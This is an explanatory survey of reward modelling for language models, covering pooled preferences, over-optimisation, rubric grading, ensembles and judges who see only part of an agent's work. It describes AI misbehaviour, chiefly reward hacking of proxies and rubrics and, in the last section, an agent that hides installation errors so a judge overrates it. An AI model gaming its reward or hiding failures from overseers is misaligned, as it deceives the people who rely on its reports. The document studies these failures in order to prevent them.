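The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. If judges pick A over B 73% of the time, the total loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, higher than B. The formula dates from 1952. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains reward models with this loss, and notes that the comparisons are noisy and often come from language models acting as judges.

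An ideal observer would keep track of several things that the score leaves out:

- Who is judging. The network's input is a prompt and a response, so two judges who disagree look the same as one judge who wavers.
- Why they chose as they did. One judge may be rating helpfulness and another safety, or a judge may like a response only for what it will lead to.
- How sure to be. The score is a point estimate, with nothing to show whether it rests on three similar comparisons or three thousand. This becomes a problem when training pushes hard for high scores.

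Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the same assumption. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Turning this around gives the reward gap that would make a given policy the best one:

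r(a) − r(b) = λ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − λ ln(π(b)/π₀(b))

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. If λ = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the implied reward gap is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69. This gap predicts that judges prefer a to b two thirds of the time. DPO puts the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly, but it still assumes that one reward function explains every judge's choices.

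### Counting heads

Suppose 60% of judges value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Each judge always picks the response they value more. The reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B has the higher average value, at 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

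No other method could do better from the same comparisons. If B were worth only 1 to the people who like it, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average value (0.6 against 0.4). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that for any method that learns from such comparisons alone, there is some population whose average preferences it gets wrong. An ideal observer with the same evidence would know that it couldn't tell the two populations apart, and it could ask people how much they care. If judges rated each response on a common numerical scale, ordinary regression would recover the averages.

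Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Their main theorem is that when there is hidden context and every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another response from the set.

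They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for university. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the money.

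The Borda count also depends on how often judges see each alternative. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three responses and two equally common types of people. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences change. Even unlimited data would not fix this. They then use 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much different groups value each answer. Changing how often each answer appears could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136.

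Another of their examples shows how a response that nobody loves can win. Three equally common types of people judge summaries:

| Summary | Worth to type 1 | Worth to type 2 | Worth to type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest score even though it has the lowest average value.

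A voting rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can help it by voting against its closest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better of the two responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies ways of combining preferences that remove this incentive, such as letting one randomly chosen participant decide.

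### How much pooling can lose

The 60/40 example is unusually harsh because its judges always pick the option they prefer. If they followed the Bradley–Terry formula, those who like A by 1 would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who like B by 10 would nearly always pick B. A would then win only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly favour B, though by 0.25 instead of the true average difference of 3.4. The model can do this because, as in inverse reinforcement learning, inconsistent choices give information about how strong people's preferences are.

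In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much value can still be lost when people's preferences are pooled. In their model, each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter β. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

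If each person judges only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. With β = 5, for example, there is a population for which every method delivers less than half of the achievable value. RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β if the language model has to stay close to its starting point, and it may have no upper limit if the paired responses are also related.

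An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum of about β/2. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, so it doesn't need a single score that explains everyone's preferences. Gölz and colleagues describe the person the ordinary score represents as a "mythical user".

These are worst cases, and pooling often does well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the reward model ranks responses by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The 60/40 example doesn't meet this condition because opinions of B vary far more than opinions of A.

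Shirali and colleagues measured the difference with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They relabelled a standard set of chatbot comparisons as if the labels came from three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average preference in 89.6% of test cases. A method that had labels from every type for every comparison agreed in 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, so the choice between DPO and a reward model made far more difference than pooling did.

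The better method keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type prefers A by 1 and the other prefers B by 3, so their preferences for B over A add up to −1 + 3 = 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both types then pick B e² (about 7.4) times as often as both pick A. Unanimous choices therefore give the average preference. But the two types in this example agree only 29% of the time, so the method discards 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard disagreements in this way.

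Pooling needs none of these extra labels, and the judges can remain anonymous. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a single standard may also be preferable for matters of truth and safety. A small group with extreme preferences can dominate an average, so average value is not always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group "could be quite dangerous".

### Scoring the disagreement

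Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model is trained on judgments made for different purposes. They used a public dataset collected by Anthropic, in which judges rated about half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all of it isn't given the criterion the judges used for each comparison.

Their test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, the reward model scored one safe response and one harmful response. The researchers also checked how often its scores matched human judgments of which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

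| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the remedy they propose. A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, each with a probability. If a response is helpful but harmful, disagreement among the judges should spread its scores widely. The cautious version scores a response by the bottom 1% of its range, so a response that some judges would strongly reject gets a low score. The improvement comes entirely from this caution, since the same model's average scores favored harmful responses more often than the standard model's scores did.

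The spread also helps developers notice hidden context. Differences between responses explained 63% of the variation in scores in the model trained just on helpfulness and 53% in the model trained just on harmlessness, but only 41% in the model trained on both.

The range describes disagreement among judges, not the model's uncertainty, so even with unlimited data the model would assign a wide range to a response that divides people. The range also can't correct the 60/40 example, because the choices there contain no evidence that B is worth 10 to anyone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops another reward model with a distribution of scores and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach.

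### Learning who is judging

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy at most 51% of them, while one that adapts its answer to each user could satisfy everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for personalised reward models.

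Their model gives each response a list of features, which it learns from many people's comparisons. Each person has a weight for every feature, and a response's score for that person is the weighted sum of its features. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the model only has to learn the weights, which is a quick and well-understood calculation.

Barreto and colleagues tested a personalised reward model on 500 simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Two general language models from 2024, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on human choices stood in for people, and the personalised model usually matched or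 beat the pooled one. But the researchers had first removed the comparisons on which nearly all the stand-ins agreed, which favoured personalisation.

They also explain when pooling should work better. If everyone agrees, a personalised model can't predict choices any better than a pooled one, and it may need more data to do as well. If people disagree, the number of judges matters more than the number of comparisons each one makes. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on the model's error that doesn't shrink to zero when the set of judges is fixed, however many comparisons each judge provides.

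Real differences between people have proved harder to learn. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, all asked by different people. Both answers are generally good, but only one meets the asker's criteria. The best reward model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked that answer for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the topic.

This figure does not measure how well Gemini can personalise, because it had no information about the person. Its success suggests that individual criteria overlap with what most people want. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful in general, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

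Reward models built for personalisation did worse, at 49% to 68%. Two of them beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same base by 6 to 10 percentage points on two of the three topics, but did slightly worse on the third. The benchmark is a poor test of some of these methods because it has only one question from each person, and they are designed to learn from several.

Ma and colleagues found that adding a person's past questions to the reward model's input made it less accurate. The reward model did better when a separate model first used those questions to infer what the person wanted and listed it as criteria. With these criteria, it was often more accurate than with no history.

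Some newer designs track more of what an ideal observer would. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single network can infer a person's reward function from a few of their comparisons without further training, a form of amortised inference. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers each person's preferences from a few comparisons, and accounts for the uncertainty in the result.

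### Means mistaken for ends

A reward model can go wrong even if all the judges want the same thing. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that mistaking a means for an end can lead to serious misalignment.

Their main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, M. At each step the agent can move or stay:

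- From the common state, moving reaches the stepping stone with a small probability, ε, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
- From the stepping stone, moving always reaches the goal.
- From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state.

If ε = 0.1 and M = 20, an agent that always moves earns 1.58 per step on average, the best possible. An agent that stops at the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

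Judges now compare pairs of single steps, taking into account where each step leads, as people do when they choose a car for how well it will age. Reaching the stepping stone from the common state takes ten steps on average. The judges therefore value being at the stepping stone 10 × 1.58 = 15.8 more than being in the common state, even though the stepping stone itself is unpleasant. By the same reasoning, they value being at the goal 18.4 more than being in the common state.

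Standard reward learning assumes that judges choose only by the rewards in the steps they see. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned score equals the judges' valuation plus a constant:

| State | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 15.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.4 |

An agent that always moves averages a learned score of 2.9 per step because it spends most of its time in the common state, while an agent that stays on the stepping stone averages 15.8. Maximising the learned score therefore produces the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only 1.12 when ε = 0.1.

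When judges compare longer stretches of behaviour, the learned score becomes a mixture of the true reward and the judges' valuation. Even if the valuation has a weight of only 10%, the proof guarantees the worst policy whenever M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30.

The theorems cover only this small example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in other settings if an agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states but can easily stay in states that lead to them. They say their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real systems. A chatbot that writes one answer and stops has little chance to stay in such states, so the risk should be greater for systems that act over many steps.

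Some evidence comes from video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, researchers trained an agent with a learned reward function, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In effective treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success might keep asking patients to resist only briefly, because a cured patient would provide no further reward.

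An observer with the right likelihood model could learn more from the same choices. It would assume that judges add the rewards they see to the rewards they expect later, and would try to separate the two. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any system could do this perfectly.

The result also depends on what the judges rate. If they scored each action by how much worse it is than the best available one, the learned score would favour the same policies as the true reward. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned score only approximated this measure.

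### Replacing the score with a rubric

Some developers have stopped using single-score reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two replacements. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, training relies on fixed rules or test cases. For other tasks, the language model itself grades responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this second method needs little human annotation.

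For its next release, the company put most of its effort into creating tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the improvement from this stage of training to better tasks and training environments, and none to new algorithms.

Unlike a pooled score, a rubric records why a response is good. But the same criteria apply to everyone unless the developer writes or infers different ones for each person, and somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. A rubric that gives marks for progress can also repeat the mistake of treating means as ends. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent whose designers gave it points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap.

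## Trusting a single estimated reward

Reinforcement learning against a reward model searches for the responses that score highest on a single estimate of the reward. Using one estimate is harmless when an assistant plans with the average of its posterior and has nothing more to learn. But most systems use the reward function that best fits the data, or one written by a designer, and treat it as exact. As they search harder for high scores, they find more of its errors.

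### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an assistant picks a restaurant for someone who would enjoy all of them equally, so each has a true value of 0. Each of the assistant's estimates is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.54 among 10 restaurants and 3.24 among 1,000. So the more restaurants the assistant considers, the more it overestimates the one it picks, whose true value is still 0.

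Now suppose the true values also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If values and errors both follow bell curves, then:

expected true value = estimate × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is one half, so half of any high estimate is error:

| Restaurants considered | Estimate for the chosen one | Its true value | Overestimate |
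|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In this example, a wider search still finds better restaurants, but the overestimate can lead to bad decisions. With 1,000 restaurants, the assistant would accept a journey that lowers the person's reward by 3 for a meal worth 2.29.

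A Bayesian assistant would halve every estimate before acting, and its expectations would then be right on average. Shrinking the estimates can change which restaurant it picks only if some are noisier than others, because noisier estimates shrink more. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply a correction of this kind to experiments at Meta, where the changes that look best in testing tend to perform worse after launch. The correction reduced the bias more than existing methods did.

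### The robot and the lava

A hand-written reward function is also a point estimate. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests the robot on maps of grass and dirt. It later comes across lava, which she never considered, and if it treats her reward function as correct, it may drive straight through.

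Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about the one she meant. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) = exp(β V) / Z

Here V is the true reward the robot would earn on the training maps by following the written reward function. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with writing a reward function as the action. Because no training map contains lava, candidate true reward functions that differ only in the value of lava make the written one equally likely, so the posterior over lava's value is the same as the prior.

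Z is hard to compute because it adds up exp(β V) for every reward function the engineer could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Z also depends on the true reward function, so unlike P(D), it doesn't cancel when an algorithm compares two candidates for that function. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood "doubly intractable".

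Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of reward functions the engineer might have written and plans for each. The second replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over the paths the robot could take. This amounts to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as if the engineer had demonstrated the robot's training behaviour β times.

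A robot that keeps a posterior over reward functions can still enter lava if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose each step loses 1, the route across a lava square takes 4 steps, and the route around it takes 6. The posterior gives entering lava an equal chance of being worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so the expected reward is −4 for crossing and −6 for going around, and the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. Crossing then scores −14, so the robot goes around. A prior that treated unfamiliar terrain as more often bad than good could have the same effect.

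On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it headed for a target that both recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward depended directly on those numbers, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that covered only dirt, grass and targets and could misclassify lava as a target.

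Trusting the written reward is a modelling error that faster planning can't fix, because the robot would still enter the lava. Inverse reward design uses more computation to correct the error, but it works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. It also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, not systematic.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Training a language model against a reward model can raise its score while making its responses worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring this with people would require a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion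 parameters on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed these curves:

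- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constant a measures how much the true score gains from optimisation, and b measures how strongly those gains reverse. If, for illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 with about 148 responses and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Halving b would double the peak and move it to about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

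Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Random noise like that in the restaurant example can't explain the fall, because the true value in that example keeps rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the proxy score it above every response without the flaw. Best-of-10 picks a flawed response 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

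One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO. But not every flawed proxy produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because it still ranks responses correctly.

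### Rubrics and judges that reason

Training against rubrics also leads to over-optimisation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against rubrics. On a separate medical test, the model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, its score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

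Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. In science, this reduced the fall to 18.0 points with 30% left out and 16.4 points with 50% left out.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge with a panel of three frontier models. For the medical model, they measured the share of criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied but all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

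Even with the strong judge, the rubric introduced errors. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and 9% to errors it should avoid. The rubric's incompleteness is a modelling error, because a perfect judge would apply the same rubric.

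A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained better writing models, according to a larger gold model. Larger judges also generally trained better writing models, even when the judge was already larger than the model it trained.

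The gold model also answered immediately, so it may share the immediate judges' preferences. A different judge preferred the stories of writers trained by immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show whether it does.

### Ensembles and shared blind spots

Developers could train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, using the ensemble as a rough substitute for a posterior. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Coste and colleagues tested two cautious ways to combine the scores, either taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. If three models score one response at 6, 6 and −3 and another at 2, 2 and 2, the first response has the higher average, but taking the lowest score ranks the second above it.

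Neither rule helps if every model makes the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it, because their members have similar weaknesses. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging the scores of several judges reduces error. If J judges have errors with variance 1 and the correlation between any two is ρ, the average has an error variance of 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J. With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. Under their assumptions, picking the highest-scoring of K responses overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias. If the errors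 are normally distributed, v is the error variance of the average. With the same five judges, this limit is 1.7 for 10 responses and 2.9 for 1,000.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges do not share. If every judge scores a response 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a checkable answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for its members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

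In a small test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a weak model. Choosing by average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems. Choosing by lowest score and choosing with a disagreement penalty each gave one for 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On average, five judges together chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did.

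In the lava example, the posterior includes reward functions in which lava is terrible, because nothing in training ruled them out. An ensemble may include no such function, because its reward models are trained on the same comparisons and may all generalise in the same wrong way.

### When a small error becomes a large loss

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out catastrophe. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the true value to its lowest possible level.

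Their first model has a finite number of outcomes, each worth between 0 and 1. If people consider no outcome perfect, a single error can make the proxy catastrophic by giving the worst outcome the highest score. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, and one of the four settings causes a crash. A proxy can be right about the other three and still score the crash highest. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a test would have to rule out errors in all of them. Perfect outcomes provide some protection. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect and the rest are not all equally bad, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 101 outcomes.

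In the second model, outcomes vary continuously. For any accuracy test, however strict, some catastrophic proxy passes, because a narrow spike in the proxy at the worst outcome barely affects its average accuracy. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used a similar spike in their proof about steering angles.

In the third model, the proxy includes everything people value but may trade those things off differently. A restaurant system rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. But it will never waste ingredients, so it always ends at an efficient compromise, where improving one thing means worsening another. Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy can guarantee a bad result only if some efficient compromise is that bad. If people would accept any of these compromises, the wrong trade-off does limited harm.

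These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural. They suggest limiting optimisation, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best. If badly overrated options make up 0.1% of the total, a quantilizer that picks from the top 5% chooses one at most 2% of the time, while a maximiser could choose one every time.

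### The cost of caution

Planning for the worst case can make an assistant nearly useless. Suppose the assistant in the kitchen example is 99% sure that its colleague wants tea. Making tea has an expected reward of 9.8, compared with 8 for asking first. A worst-case planner would ask anyway, because the wrong drink would earn −10. If it couldn't ask and doing nothing earned 0, it would never make a drink.

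The lava-avoiding robot has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid something good it had never seen, such as "a giant pot of gold". Its behaviour also depends on what it treats as a safe reference point. If staying put has a guaranteed value of zero, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay put. The method worked best when the robot compared its options with typical behaviour on the training maps.

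The usual precaution for language models is to penalise movement away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model. A strong penalty can also prevent real improvement. In a test by Raychev and colleagues, reducing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's best gold rating from under 400 to more than 1,100.

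Stopping training at the right time would avoid both problems, but the training score doesn't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability the same model assigned to those answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

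An assistant that can ask questions can avoid being either reckless or too cautious to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and a posterior helps the assistant choose them. In the lava example, the robot needs to ask only whether lava is dangerous.

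## Judges who see only part of what happened

A reward model can also go wrong because its judges did not see everything the assistant did. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software may read only the end of the log before giving a thumbs up. Their rating depends on what they believe happened, but standard RLHF treats it as a rating of what actually happened.

### Feedback from beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge of this kind. The agent's work is a sequence of states, s, and its return, G(s), is the sum of the rewards in those states. The judge sees only a sequence of observations, o, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each sequence of states given those observations. The judge values the work at its average return under that belief:

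V(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The judge then chooses between two pieces of work by the Boltzmann formula:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′)))

An ideal observer would use this formula as its likelihood model. Standard training replaces V with G, as if the judge had seen every state. If each state always produces the same observation, a reward model trained this way on unlimited comparisons learns V instead of G, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises how good the work looks to the judge.

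A perfect Bayesian judge who knew exactly how the agent behaves would still be right on average. But in this model the judge's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the agent.

### Hiding failures and proving success

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The reward for this step is 10 if it succeeds and -5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the attempt, but a hidden failure has a reward of -6 because the user dislikes having errors hidden.

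Suppose the installation works half the time. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not errors are hidden, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The judge considers a hidden failure and stopping equally likely explanations for that log. The hidden failure has a return of −5 and stopping has a return of 1, so the judge values the log at their average, −2.

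| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | How it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training picks the last option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent's policy looks better than the best policy and the judge overestimates it by more (here by 1.5 on average, compared with 0 for the best policy). The definition does not require the agent to intend anything.

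A more suspicious judge would prevent this. Once the judge is more than 5/6 sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, hiding errors looks worse than logging them. But if the judge is 90% sure and CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the best policy is to stop, which is worth 1, yet the judge values it at −4.4. The judge correctly values trying to install CUDA and logging the result at −2.5, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

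This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to stop the judge from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if the policy that looks best to the judge isn't actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. How good a policy looks equals its true return, plus the judge's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. The result also covers DPO, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

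### What a better model of the judge can recover

In the CUDA example, the developer can't identify the judge's return function even with exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs and the right likelihood model. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can infer only the average value of the two cases from the judge's choices. If the judge considers them equally likely, adding 100 to one value and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of those choices. Some return functions that fit the data perfectly would therefore reward the agent for suppressing errors.

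In a second example, the comparisons do reveal the true return. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library, which produces no message if it succeeds. The judge can't tell a silent success from not trying, but other logs are enough to work out the value of stopping after Python. Suppose stopping is worth 1, and the judge values the silent log at 1.5 and gives success a 10% probability. Success must then be worth 6, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

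Lang and colleagues prove a general rule. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for sequences, and B the matrix that turns those returns into the judge's averages. The comparisons leave the return uncertain by a constant and by anything in

ker B ∩ im Γ

This is the set of returns that some reward function could produce and that B averages to zero. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

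In four tests with a simulated judge, standard training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the judge's beliefs found it three times. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because ambiguity remained. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

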